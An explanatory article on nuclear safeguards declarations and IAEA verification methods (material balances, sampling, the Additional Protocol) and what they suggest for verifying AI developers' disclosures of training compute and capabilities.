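# Voluntary reporting and declarations as verification tools: nuclear safeguards and the disclosure of AI compute and capabilities

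## What a declaration is, and what it means to verify one

In arms control, a declaration is a party's formal statement of what it holds or does, made so that others can rely on it or check it. Governments declare nuclear material, chemical weapons, missiles and biological laboratories, and most arms control agreements start from such declarations. More recently, researchers and officials have asked whether AI developers could make comparable declarations about the computing power that goes into their models and what those models can do. Verifying a declaration means finding out whether it is true and complete without relying on the word of the party that made it.

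Plutonium can fuel a power reactor or a bomb, and since 1997 a group of states has followed common guidelines for managing it. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, describes what these states declare. Each publishes a yearly figure for its unirradiated civil plutonium, broadly what reprocessing plants have separated from spent fuel, and an estimate of what remains inside the spent fuel. Suppose an AI developer similarly announces that training a new model took 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. The state and the developer each know the most about what they are reporting and have the most to gain from a convenient answer. An inspector can still measure the plutonium next year because it remains in storage, but the operations can't be measured directly once training is over, when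 what remains is a model, some logs and an electricity bill.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check a declaration for correctness, meaning that what the party declared is true, and for completeness, meaning that the party declared everything it should have.

A state might declare a single store with 400 kg of plutonium. If inspectors counted the containers, measured the contents and found 400 kg, the declaration would be correct. But technicians might have separated another 16 kg in an undeclared building 40 km away. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, so that building would hold enough for two. More careful measurement at the store would not reveal it. The AI developer could be in the same position. Its figure of 3 × 10^25 may be accurate for the model it released, while a larger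 model that it trained in another data centre and kept for internal use appears in no publication.

In Iran, for example, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared, after visits in 2019 and 2020. It then sought explanations, including through a series of high-level meetings. Inspectors could not have found those particles by rechecking the inventory at a declared plant.

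Inspectors can finish checking whether a declaration is correct, because it lists the places and quantities to examine, but the search for anything it omits has no natural end. The IAEA concedes that it cannot give "absolute assurance" that a declaration is complete, only credible assurance. Its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state, not only the declared material, remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency evaluates everything it knows about the state and looks for signs of diverted material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere else. The broader conclusion therefore means that a wide search found no such signs, which is weaker than proof. Reaching it also takes time. The EU told the agency's governing board in June 2026 that the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states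 and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the necessary agreements.

Whether a declaration is complete also depends on what the state had to declare. The IAEA defines undeclared material as material that a state has not declared *and had a duty to declare*. For example, under the basic agreement that most states have with the IAEA, safeguards procedures do not apply to ore at the mine, so a state that never mentions its uranium mines has left nothing out. A state that has also accepted the further agreement known as the Additional Protocol must give information about its mines, so failing to mention them is an omission. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers are a more extreme case. They choose which civil facilities to list for the IAEA, which selects some for safeguards and then aims only to detect material leaving those facilities improperly.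 The arrangement does not include a complete account of the country's plutonium.

If no rule specifies which models and training runs an AI developer must include in its report, an outsider may be able to show that the report is false but has no standard for calling it incomplete.

### Three streams of information

IAEA safeguards (the accounting, inspection and analysis by which the agency checks on nuclear material) draw on three sources of information. States submit reports, some mandatory and some voluntary. The agency gathers its own evidence through inspections, measurements and analysis at headquarters. The rest comes from scientific papers, trade records, news reports, satellite images, and information that one government volunteers about another. According to the IAEA, state reports and its own activities provide the great majority of the information it uses. *Mapping IAEA Verification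 Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes the system's success to comparing each source with the others, since a state that wants to deceive has to keep its reports consistent with evidence it does not control.

North Korea shows what the IAEA can still learn when a state stops cooperating. It expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, and the agency now watches the country mainly by satellite. This monitoring was enough for the IAEA's director general to report in November 2026 that North Korea had built an extension to a uranium-enrichment plant, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. But satellite images can't show what nuclear material is inside the plant, or how much.

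### Three degrees of obligation

Declarations also differ in what follows if a party simply does not make one.

When a declaration is voluntary, a party can withhold it without breaching any obligation. For example, a company that has made no promise to disclose and has no legal duty to do so can publish a detailed account of one model and nothing about the next.

A public political commitment makes it harder to stay silent. Under the plutonium guidelines, for example, the participating states announced a policy, and a state that stopped publishing its figures would have to explain itself, though not to a court. The IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme, which dates from 1993, is close to such a commitment. States join through an exchange of letters and then report nuclear material, and trade in certain equipment, that their agreements do not cover. The IAEA (2016) points out in a guide for governments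 that a state that joins such a scheme commits itself to providing the information.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons is legally required to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. The initial report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. A state that omits material from this report breaks the agreement, whatever it intended to do with the material.

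The word "voluntary" causes the most confusion with the Additional Protocol, which widens what a state reports and where inspectors may go. No state has to join it. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The Jerusalem Post reported in November 2026 that Saudi Arabia had recently accepted a comprehensive agreement and had not signed the protocol, so it had no obligations under the protocol. But a state with a comprehensive agreement that brings the protocol into force must accept every measure in the model text and submit its first declaration within 180 days. Its later reports are also mandatory.

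So a state that "reports voluntarily" may be free to stop tomorrow, or it may have chosen years ago to take on a duty it now has to meet. Iran's case falls somewhere between. It agreed to implement the protocol as part of the 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers, but never ratified it, and stopped implementing it in 2021 as the deal collapsed. The same ambiguity exists in AI. Krawec describes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as voluntary measures that developers can use to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. A developer may decline to follow the code but must still comply with the Act.

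### What an AI developer can declare

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, computers work through large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 950 years to complete 3 × 10^25 of them. Twenty thousand such chips at full speed would need a little over 17 days.

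That scale is why people interested in verification look at compute first. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, notes that large training runs need big physical clusters of chips, that few companies own them, and that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board lists the amount of compute, and how a developer divides it between training models and running them, among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future, but it is much less hopeful about verifying what goes on inside a model. Compute is still a less reliable guide to danger than plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today, but better algorithms may reduce the compute that a high-risk model requires, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification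 and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) observes, so a threshold in FLOP would need regular revision.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and either the developer or an outsider may run it. A tester might give a model a hundred computer-security problems and report that it solved forty. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and how long it could work. The forty successes show that the model can solve at least those problems, but the sixty failures may reflect a poor set-up. A report of evaluation results can also be correct but incomplete, as when a developer reports one score accurately and omits a second test on which the model did alarmingly well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts evaluation results among the claims that a verification system for AI might cover.

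Developers usually publish such results in a system card, also called a model card, which describes a model's capabilities, the tests it went through and the safety measures around it. System cards have become widespread among the leading companies since 2019, and Krawec considers them the closest AI equivalent to the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme. She suggests that companies could add summaries of compute use, known cases of misuse, specific results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and announcements of outside audits. The comparison is fair in that both kinds of reporting are voluntary, but it is weaker on who receives the report. States send their declarations to the IAEA in confidence, so they can include commercially sensitive detail, and inspectors can follow up. A system card is public, so any researcher with access to the model can dispute it, but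 the company has good commercial reasons to keep it vague and there is no inspectorate to follow up on it.

### What a declaration does before anyone checks it

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. An unchecked declaration still has uses.

A declaration sets a baseline for checking later findings. The IAEA builds a single inventory of a country's nuclear material from the state's initial report and updates it with each later report and inspection. Suppose a state declares no plutonium this year and an inspector finds three kilograms two years later. The state has to explain where the plutonium came from because it had earlier declared none.

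A declaration also gives other people something specific to contradict. The IAEA compares what exporting states report sending with what importing states report receiving, and sends each government a list of the shipments that do not match. It ignores only differences below about 0.002 of a significant quantity (16 grams for plutonium). The IAEA can therefore detect one state's false entry from another state's honest one before any inspector travels. Under the Additional Protocol, it also asks a state with nothing to report under a given heading to write "nothing to declare", which is a claim that could be false, whereas a blank could be an oversight. In AI, a published compute figure would give an employee who knew it was wrong a definite statement to dispute.

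Inspectors also learn from declarations where to go. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told its board in 1991 that no inspectorate could search an entire country blind. Lists of sites and materials make the task manageable, and declarations can be more useful still when operators submit them before they know when inspectors will come. At some plants, the operator sends data on shipments and material in process to a secure electronic mailbox, sometimes daily, and the IAEA then inspects at random and at short notice to compare the figures with the material.

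The same guidance can mislead, because inspectors who follow the declaration spend their time on what the state was willing to show. Baker found that the early nuclear safeguards system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in each case outsiders discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.

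## Checking a nuclear declaration against the material

At a declared plant, inspectors start with the operator's books. These record nuclear material the way a bank statement records money, with an opening balance, deposits, withdrawals and a closing balance. But plutonium powder can't be counted like cash. A plant that turns it into fuel has to weigh and sample it, and no measurement is exact, so even an honest operator's books will rarely match the stock. Inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy should concern them.

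A plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder might handle 800 kg of plutonium a year. Japan is building a plant of this type and told the IAEA in 2024 that it expected to finish the main building by March 2028, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025).

### A year in the accounts

The state and the IAEA first agree how to divide the plant into "material balance areas". According to the *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (IAEA, 2008), these are areas where the operator can measure all material that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. Most facilities have only one, but the handbook suggests three for a fuel plant: a store for incoming powder, the processing line, and a store for finished fuel. In the two stores, staff can count the containers or finished fuel that hold the plutonium.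 Most of the measurement error arises on the processing line. Giving the line its own account makes a small loss there easier to see, because the large stocks in the stores no longer obscure it.

A state that wants to protect a trade secret can ask for a special balance area around the sensitive part of a plant. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat call this area a "black box". Inspectors normally stay out of it during routine inspections, so they have to work from what goes in and what comes out.

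Suppose the plant receives ten containers in January, and the supplier lists their total plutonium content as 20 kg. The operator records the supplier's figure in an inventory change report. If its own measurement then gives 19.9 kg, it leaves that entry unchanged and reports the missing 0.1 kg separately as a "shipper/receiver difference". It also reports finished fuel that leaves, material that goes to waste, and any accidental loss or gain, but it does not have to report movements inside a balance area. The reports go to the national authority, which sends them to the IAEA within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened, as Fischer and colleagues explain. National law usually makes the operator responsible for reporting. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *§ 75.33 Accounting reports* requires inventory change reports and a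 periodic balance for each area.

The plant then takes stock, in most cases once a year, according to the think tank FDD (2017). Staff clean out the processing line as far as they can, measure what they find, and list every batch in a physical inventory listing. A material balance report accompanies the list and compares the measured stock with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

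Suppose the plant began the year with 60 kg of plutonium, received 800 kg, shipped 790 kg as fuel and sent 5 kg to waste. According to its records, it should have 65 kg left. Staff find 62 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. If they had found 67 kg, the unaccounted-for amount would have been −2 kg and the plant would appear to have gained plutonium, which also happens at plants that report honestly.

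At a reactor or storage facility, where all the material comes in countable items, the IAEA normally expects the amount of material unaccounted for to be zero. (Baker has sketched similar accounts for AI chips, which are also countable.) At a plant that handles powder or liquid, it expects a nonzero figure, because measurements are uncertain and some material stays in pipes and equipment. The agency treats this figure as an estimate of how much someone could have diverted, not as evidence of diversion in itself. An older set of rules, which still covers some facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, also allows for normal losses. The text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), requires a special report when more material appears to be missing than the IAEA has accepted as a normal loss for that facility.

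### Comparing the books with the plant

Every number so far came from the operator. An operator hiding the removal of 8 kg of plutonium would probably falsify its accounts to cover the gap, for example by recording the plutonium as waste or listing four empty containers as full. The balance would then come out near zero, so inspectors have to take their own measurements.

Inspectors begin by comparing the operator's records with the reports that the state submitted. During stocktaking they count the containers and check their identity numbers against the list. They weigh some containers and hold radiation detectors against others, since plutonium and uranium emit characteristic radiation that reveals roughly what a closed container holds. For a few containers they take a small sample for chemical analysis, the most accurate but slowest method. In 2019 the median time from collecting a uranium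 sample to the final evaluation was 113 days, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020). The agency had begun to shorten the wait with portable equipment that measures uranium on site, which it had used in five states by the end of that year.

After measuring a container, an inspector can seal it. If the seal is intact a year later, nobody needs to measure the contents again. The IAEA verified about 25,900 seals in 2019 and had 1,425 cameras in use or ready for use at 261 facilities. By 2025 it was replacing its old metal seals with a type inspectors can check on the spot instead of returning them to headquarters, and software was helping to review camera images at seven Canadian facilities. Seals and cameras can keep an earlier measurement valid, but they can't correct a bad one, and they are of little use for powder that workers handle every day.

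Surveillance is most valuable where inspectors cannot measure the material. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, where three reactors suffered severe damage in 2011, inspectors had re-verified about 83% of the nuclear material by the end of 2019, but they could not reach the fuel inside the damaged reactors. The IAEA therefore watched the buildings with cameras and radiation detectors, and made frequent short-notice visits, to make sure nobody could remove the fuel without its knowledge.

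All of these methods need the state's cooperation. In January 2026, the agency told Iran that it would be unable to rule out diversion of the country's declared material unless Iran reported on the facilities affected by military attacks and gave the agency access to them (IAEA, 2026). This was not a finding that Iran had diverted anything. Accounts of material also become less useful as they age. In July 2025, the agency had reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025).

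### How large a loss a balance can hide

To judge whether the missing 3 kg in the example is a loss or a measurement error, inspectors need to know how large the plant's measurement errors usually are. Suppose the plant measures the year's 800 kg of plutonium with an error of 1%. The standard deviation of the material unaccounted for is then 8 kg, which is also one significant quantity. If no plutonium were lost or diverted, the result would fall between −8 kg and +8 kg in about two years out of three, so 3 kg is unremarkable.

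A checker has to choose a figure above which to raise an alarm. An alarm at 8 kg would go off in about one honest year in six. To bring false alarms down to 5%, the checker has to set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 13 kg. But if exactly 13 kg were missing, measurement error would push the result below the threshold half the time. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the true loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations:

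(1.645 × 8 kg) + (1.645 × 8 kg) ≈ 26 kg

That is more than three significant quantities. If someone took just one, the balance would raise an alarm only about a quarter of the time. Better measurement helps a great deal, as the same calculation shows for smaller errors:

| Measurement error | Standard deviation | Alarm threshold | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
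|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 kg | 13 kg | 26 kg | 26% |
| 0.5% | 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 13 kg | 64% |
| 0.25% | 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 6.6 kg | 99% |

The kind of error matters as well as the size, and a small persistent bias causes far more trouble than random errors in individual readings. If the plant weighed 400 containers of 2 kg each, and every reading had an independent random error of 1%, the errors would largely cancel and the total would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 kg. But if the scale read 1% high every time, the total would be wrong by 8 kg. Using the same scale for everything that left the plant would reduce the problem, because the two biases would offset each other. In practice, a fuel plant weighs incoming powder but often measures the finished fuel by a different method, so the biases may not offset.

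Drawing up the balance every month would let the checker detect a sudden loss of about 2.2 kg with the same confidence, because a 1% error on the 67 kg passing through each month is only 0.67 kg. But someone who removed 0.67 kg every month would have 8 kg after a year, and each month's discrepancy would look like an ordinary measurement error. Twelve tests a year also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and errors vary independently from month to month, an honest plant would have a 46% chance of at least one alarm during the year. Each stocktaking also interrupts production.

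According to FDD, the IAEA used separate measures for these two kinds of theft when it assessed its own inspections in 2000. It gave more weight to whether inspectors had done enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity over the whole balance period than to whether they had visited often enough to catch an abrupt diversion.

### How many containers to measure

Inspectors also can't measure everything. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. According to an IAEA publication, a core group of about 275 inspectors regularly makes such visits. At each site they have to decide how many items to check.

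Suppose the plant's store holds 200 containers, each listed as holding 2 kg of plutonium. To obtain one significant quantity, someone could empty four of them and leave them on the shelf. The inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. A common approximation for the number they need to check is:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of containers to check, N is the number in the store, d is the number of empty ones, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors are willing to accept. The reasoning behind the rule is simple. If inspectors choose n containers at random, any particular container escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d empty ones escape is roughly that number multiplied by itself d times. Setting the result equal to β and solving for n gives the rule. In the example, N is 200, d is 4 and β is 0.1:

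n ≈ 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 200 × (1 − 0.562) ≈ 88

An exact calculation gives 87, so the approximation is good enough. That sample is surprisingly large, nearly half the store. To raise the chance of finding an empty container to 99%, the inspectors would have to check 137.

A careful thief would take part of the material from several containers rather than empty any. Taking half the material, 1 kg, from each of eight containers would also yield 8 kg. Inspectors would then need to check only about 50 containers, because more would be defective, but counting would no longer work and they would need an instrument that could tell a half-full container from a full one. If the thief took 40 g from all 200, checking any one container would be enough, provided that the measurement was accurate to well within 2%. Inspectors therefore do best to make quick, rough checks on many containers and slow,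 accurate ones on a few.

Some of the IAEA's newer instruments are meant to detect the removal of only part of the nuclear material in an item. The agency has approved a robotic device that detects the faint glow of spent fuel under water and can help show whether part of a fuel assembly is missing. For Japan's new fuel plant, it has tested equipment that measures plutonium during production, inside the sealed boxes where workers handle it.

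The sampling rule works only if the operator can't predict which containers the inspectors will choose. It also fails if someone can move a full container to another shelf after the inspectors have checked it. Seals and cameras help prevent that during the count.

### What inspectors found in 2019

An IAEA report to its governing board, marked for official use only, describes in unusual detail how well this system worked in 2019. Operators' measurements of powders, liquids and other loose material generally met international standards. But at 21 balance areas the agency found evidence of biased measurements, poor measurement quality or poor accounting. The discrepancies were too large, or too consistently in one direction, to be due to chance. Some were in the material unaccounted for. Others were between the supplier's and receiver's figures, or in the "difference statistic", which compares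 the operator's measurements with the inspectors'.

The IAEA evaluated the accounts of 85 balance areas that year. If the 21 were all among them, about a quarter had a serious measurement or accounting problem. The IAEA found no indication of diversion in any of the 21.

Governments should have caught such problems but were often poorly equipped to do so. In 20 states with at least one facility under safeguards, the national authority had limited ability to check operators' information before sending it to the agency. Some authorities lacked legal powers, staff or technical skills, and some were not independent of the operators they supervised. In those states, a government's declaration may do little more than repeat the operator's figures. The agency also reported that some declarations under the Additional Protocol were late or missing.

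Three states restricted inspectors' access to areas inside declared facilities. The national authorities said these areas contained no nuclear material, but the agency could not confirm this until inspectors could look. The agency may therefore be unable to confirm that a declaration is complete even at a declared facility. One of the three cases was resolved during the year.

These figures are now seven years old, and outsiders can't easily tell whether things have improved. The agency asked its board to release only the report's opening statement, background and summary, which mention weak national authorities in general terms but leave out the figures of 21 and 20. The agency still seems to consider the problem serious. In January 2024 it began a new round of its COMPASS support programme, which helps authorities in Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana with their regulations and training.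 In the year to June 2025 it also ran its first online national course on evaluating material balances.

### Why most discrepancies are errors

Measurement errors are far more common than diversion because every plant takes thousands of measurements a year, each slightly wrong, whereas diversion requires people to decide to steal plutonium and risk discovery. In 2019 the IAEA found no indication that anyone had diverted declared material in any of the 183 states where it applied safeguards. That finding is reassuring but not conclusive, given how much a material balance can miss.

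Because diversion is so rare, an alarm is usually false even when the test is good. If someone diverted material from one balance area in a thousand each year (a guess, for illustration), a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms and at most one real one across a thousand areas. An alarm would then have only about a 2% chance of being real. If diversion were ten times as common, about five alarms in six would still be false.

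When an alarm occurs, it makes more sense for inspectors to check ordinary explanations first, such as a weight entered twice, a scale that has drifted or powder left in a filter. If they accused the operator after every alarm, they would be wrong nearly every time, and operators would have a strong reason to hide awkward figures. Inspectors can ask the operator to recalibrate the scale and measure some containers again, but they need answers. In 2019, the IAEA had to make additional efforts to get clarification or support from 21 states.

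A thief could also hide behind an innocent explanation. If a plant has reported poor figures for years and everyone is used to blaming the scales, a real loss would attract little attention. Inspectors should therefore insist on better measurement even where nobody suspects theft. Looking at several years together also helps, since random errors tend to cancel over time. Suppose the plant in the example reports 8 kg missing every year for five years. No single year would reach the 13 kg alarm threshold, but the total is 40 kg. If the errors vary independently from year to year, the standard deviation of a five-year total is about 18 kg (8 kg × √5), and chance alone would produce an apparent loss at least as large as 40 kg about once in 80 times. However, a scale with a persistent bias could produce the same figures as a theft of 8 kg a year. Inspectors can't tell the two apart from the operator's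 books, so they have to test the scale against a known weight and measure the plutonium with their own instruments.

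## The Additional Protocol: reporting designed to reveal what was left out

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the programme's scale became known only after the Gulf War of 1991. Even exact accounts of the material Iraq had declared could not reveal what it had left out. The IAEA already had the legal authority to check whether a declaration was complete, but it had few means of doing so, because states reported little beyond their nuclear material and inspectors rarely went beyond the places that held it.

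The agency's staff worked on the problem for four years, according to a US State Department analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. Some of the new methods needed no new agreement with states. Inspectors could take environmental samples, wiping surfaces at declared plants and having the dust tested for traces of uranium or plutonium, and analysts could buy satellite images. But the agency needed states' consent before it could demand reports on factories, research or mines. A committee of the agency's board negotiated these demands in 1996 and 1997 (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, 2010). The board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/540.

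### What states have to report

A state can keep a bomb programme's plutonium out of its accounts, but the programme also needs buildings, research, special equipment and a supply of uranium. The protocol makes states report on all of these:

| What the state declares | What the report could help to reveal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear research that uses no nuclear material | Enrichment or reprocessing technology in development | 180 days after the protocol enters into force, then 15 May each year |
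| Manufacture of listed equipment and materials | More production than the declared programme needs | Same |
| Every building on each nuclear site, with a map | Hidden work that shares a site's staff and services | Same |
| Uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium | Uranium missing from stocks and exports | Same |
| Nuclear plans for the next ten years | Present work that fits no plan | Same |
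| Exports of listed equipment and materials | Purchases for which the importer has no declared use | 60 days after the end of each quarter |
| Imports of the same items, if the IAEA asks | Whether an export arrived, and where | 60 days after the request |

Research is on the list because engineers can develop a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) suggest deciding whether a project counts by asking whether its success would have a direct application, and whether that application would help to develop a process such as enrichment or reprocessing. Measuring chemical reaction rates for a reprocessing plant counts, while similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope does not.

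A state must report any such research that it funds, authorises or controls, anywhere in the world. It need only make "every reasonable effort" to report purely private research, and only when that research concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of some kinds of waste. The reporting requirement doesn't cover research on the explosive parts of a bomb.

The building reports are surprisingly detailed. The guidelines include specimen forms for an invented country, Ruritania, whose main research site has 26 entries, including a cafeteria, a visitor centre and four security gates. The IAEA asks for this detail because a nuclear site already has the trained staff, equipment and services that a hidden laboratory would need. The state draws the site boundary itself and could leave a building outside it, so the guidelines recommend that it explain any odd shape. Ruritania's map excludes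 three buildings that once housed studies of uranium ore. An attached note explains that private companies have bought them and are willing to meet the IAEA.

The manufacturing list covers 15 activities, including the production of centrifuge rotor tubes, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. States report only actual production, so they need not declare a factory that could make rotor tubes but has made none.

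These reports can also arrive when a secret programme is already well advanced, even if the state meets every deadline. Each annual update covers the previous calendar year, so a state whose workshop starts making rotor tubes on 1 January need not declare it until 15 May of the following year, more than 16 months later. A state can take about five months to report an export. For comparison, the IAEA puts a route to bomb material in its most urgent category if a state could complete it in two years or less.

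### Comparing one report with another

The specimen forms contain a gap of the kind analysts look for. Ruritania reports that in June 2001 it exported 34 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite made by United Carbon, but its manufacturing declaration lists a different graphite producer, Specialty Metals. The entries are only examples, and the mismatch is probably accidental. An analyst who found it in a real declaration would want to know whether Ruritania had left a factory off its list or United Carbon had sold old stock.

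Comparing reports from two states can expose more. Suppose another country reports that it shipped 500 centrifuge rotor tubes to an address in Ruritania. Ruritania has declared one small pilot enrichment plant and a workshop that can already make about 200 tubes a year, so it has no declared use for 500 more. The IAEA can ask Ruritania to confirm the delivery. Under the guidelines, Ruritania's answer must be specific enough to support a request for a visit.

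This matching is less complete than the matching of nuclear material shipments, which both exporter and importer report. An importer of equipment has to report only when the IAEA asks it to confirm an export that another state has reported. A shipment from a state without an Additional Protocol may therefore not appear in any mandatory report, although some states volunteer such information.

Reports on mines and stocks allow a rough uranium balance for the whole country. Ruritania's specimen form gives its uranium production as 250 tonnes a year. If it also reported exports of 180 tonnes and a 30-tonne rise in stocks, and sent nothing for processing, 40 tonnes would be unaccounted for. That is four significant quantities of natural uranium, so the agency would certainly ask about it. A gap of a few tonnes would mean much less, because the protocol does not require detailed accounts of such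 material and a state need not report a store that holds a tonne or less.

All of these comparisons depend on what governments choose to write, and two governments could agree on a false story. Satellite images, commercial trade data and environmental samples are harder to arrange in advance. The guidelines call for coordinates on each site map, so that analysts can find the declared buildings in a satellite image and notice any that are missing from the map. The IAEA also uses satellites that often revisit the same place, and radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. A network of laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission helps the agency analyse samples. In 2025 the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared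 responsibility* (2026).

For each state, a group of specialists works out how it could obtain material for a bomb, for example by diverting spent fuel from a declared reactor and extracting the plutonium in a secret plant. The group estimates how long each route would take by using a model of an undeclared plant with standard processing times. The agency focuses most on short routes and those through the most sensitive material. It had used the latest version of this method for 45 states by mid-2025, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

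### Visits to check for what is missing

When the comparisons leave a question open, inspectors may have to visit. The protocol allows "complementary access" to check for undeclared material or activities, or to resolve an inconsistency in a state's reports. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for an inspection, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice. They may look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors.

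The agency's right of access is limited. Under the model text, it may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can't work through the list of buildings one by one. To visit a factory or laboratory away from a nuclear site, the agency needs a question or inconsistency to resolve, and it usually has to let the state explain first. It can also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state has not declared. If the state can't let inspectors in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or in some other way.

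A state may also ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. The state might, for example, cover equipment or keep inspectors out of part of a room. The guidelines encourage states to identify in advance the places where they will want managed access, and Ruritania does so for part of its enrichment development building. These restrictions must still let inspectors give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. How much inspectors need to see is a matter of judgement, and a state with something to hide would argue that they need to see less.

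Short notice is useful only if an inspector can enter the country. The IAEA had problems with inspectors' visas in about a tenth of states in 2019. About a fifth restricted which inspectors they would accept or were slow to accept them. The agency said this sometimes limited its ability to respond when its inspection needs changed.

With 24 hours' warning, a state has time to move equipment but is much less likely to be able to remove every trace of uranium, so the right to take samples matters more than the right to look around. The duty to report can also reveal undeclared activity without a visit. In 2004, while preparing its first declarations under the protocol, South Korea disclosed enrichment experiments that it had never reported.

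### The broader conclusion and its reward

The agency can draw the broader conclusion only if the state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023*, evaluators look for signs of hidden material and check whether the state provided the required information and the promised access. They must also address every anomaly and inconsistency.

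Without a protocol, the agency's usual finding covers only declared material, so it can be true even if a state failed to declare a reactor. In 2023 the agency concluded that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful activities. In the same document, it repeated its assessment that a building destroyed in Syria in 2007 was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt were among the other states without a protocol in force that year.

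States that earn the broader conclusion can have lighter inspections, known as "integrated safeguards", because some declared material is dangerous only in combination with a hidden plant. Spent fuel contains plutonium, for example, but a state has to reprocess the fuel to get it out. If the agency is reasonably confident that no secret reprocessing plant exists, it can check the spent fuel less often. Seventy of the 74 states with the broader conclusion had integrated safeguards for at least part of 2023.

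The arrangement saves operators time and helps the agency, whose budget has not kept pace with the material and facilities it has to check. But if the conclusion were wrong, the agency would have missed a hidden plant and then reduced its checks on the material that the plant needed. The agency limits this risk by repeating the evaluation every year. In 2019 it could not renew the conclusion for one state, identified as Libya in a note on a published copy of its report. Ukraine again went without the conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

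### Missing and late declarations

Many states send their declarations late or not at all. In 2019 the IAEA received declarations from 113 states, about 80% of those with an Additional Protocol in force. Another 23 sent none, and 16 of these had never sent even a first declaration. Eighteen states sent theirs very late, and ten of them had done so before. Each year from 2013 to 2019, the agency found problems with declarations in over 30% of the states required to submit them, and the problems persisted in more than half of those states.

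No later count of missing declarations seems to be public. The statement for 2023 mentions difficulties with the information states provide, but does not give the number of states that submitted it late or not at all. The agency does publish the number of broader conclusions. In the table, the 2024 figures come from the IAEA, and the 2025 total is the sum of the two groups the European Union mentioned.

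| Year | States with both agreements in force | States with the broader conclusion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 131 | 69 | 53% |
| 2023 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
| 2024 | 137 | 75 | 55% |
| 2025 | 138 | 75 | 54% |

The agency has added six states in six years, but it had 63 evaluations open for 2025, compared with 62 for 2019. New protocols have brought in states to evaluate about as fast as the agency has finished evaluating others.

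There is a good case for not worrying much about the missing declarations. Of the 23 states that failed to submit them in 2019, 21 had a "small quantities protocol", a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. Most of them would probably have written "nothing to declare" on nearly every form. The agency said none of that year's problems with reports, access or cooperation had given it reason to suspect a weapons programme.

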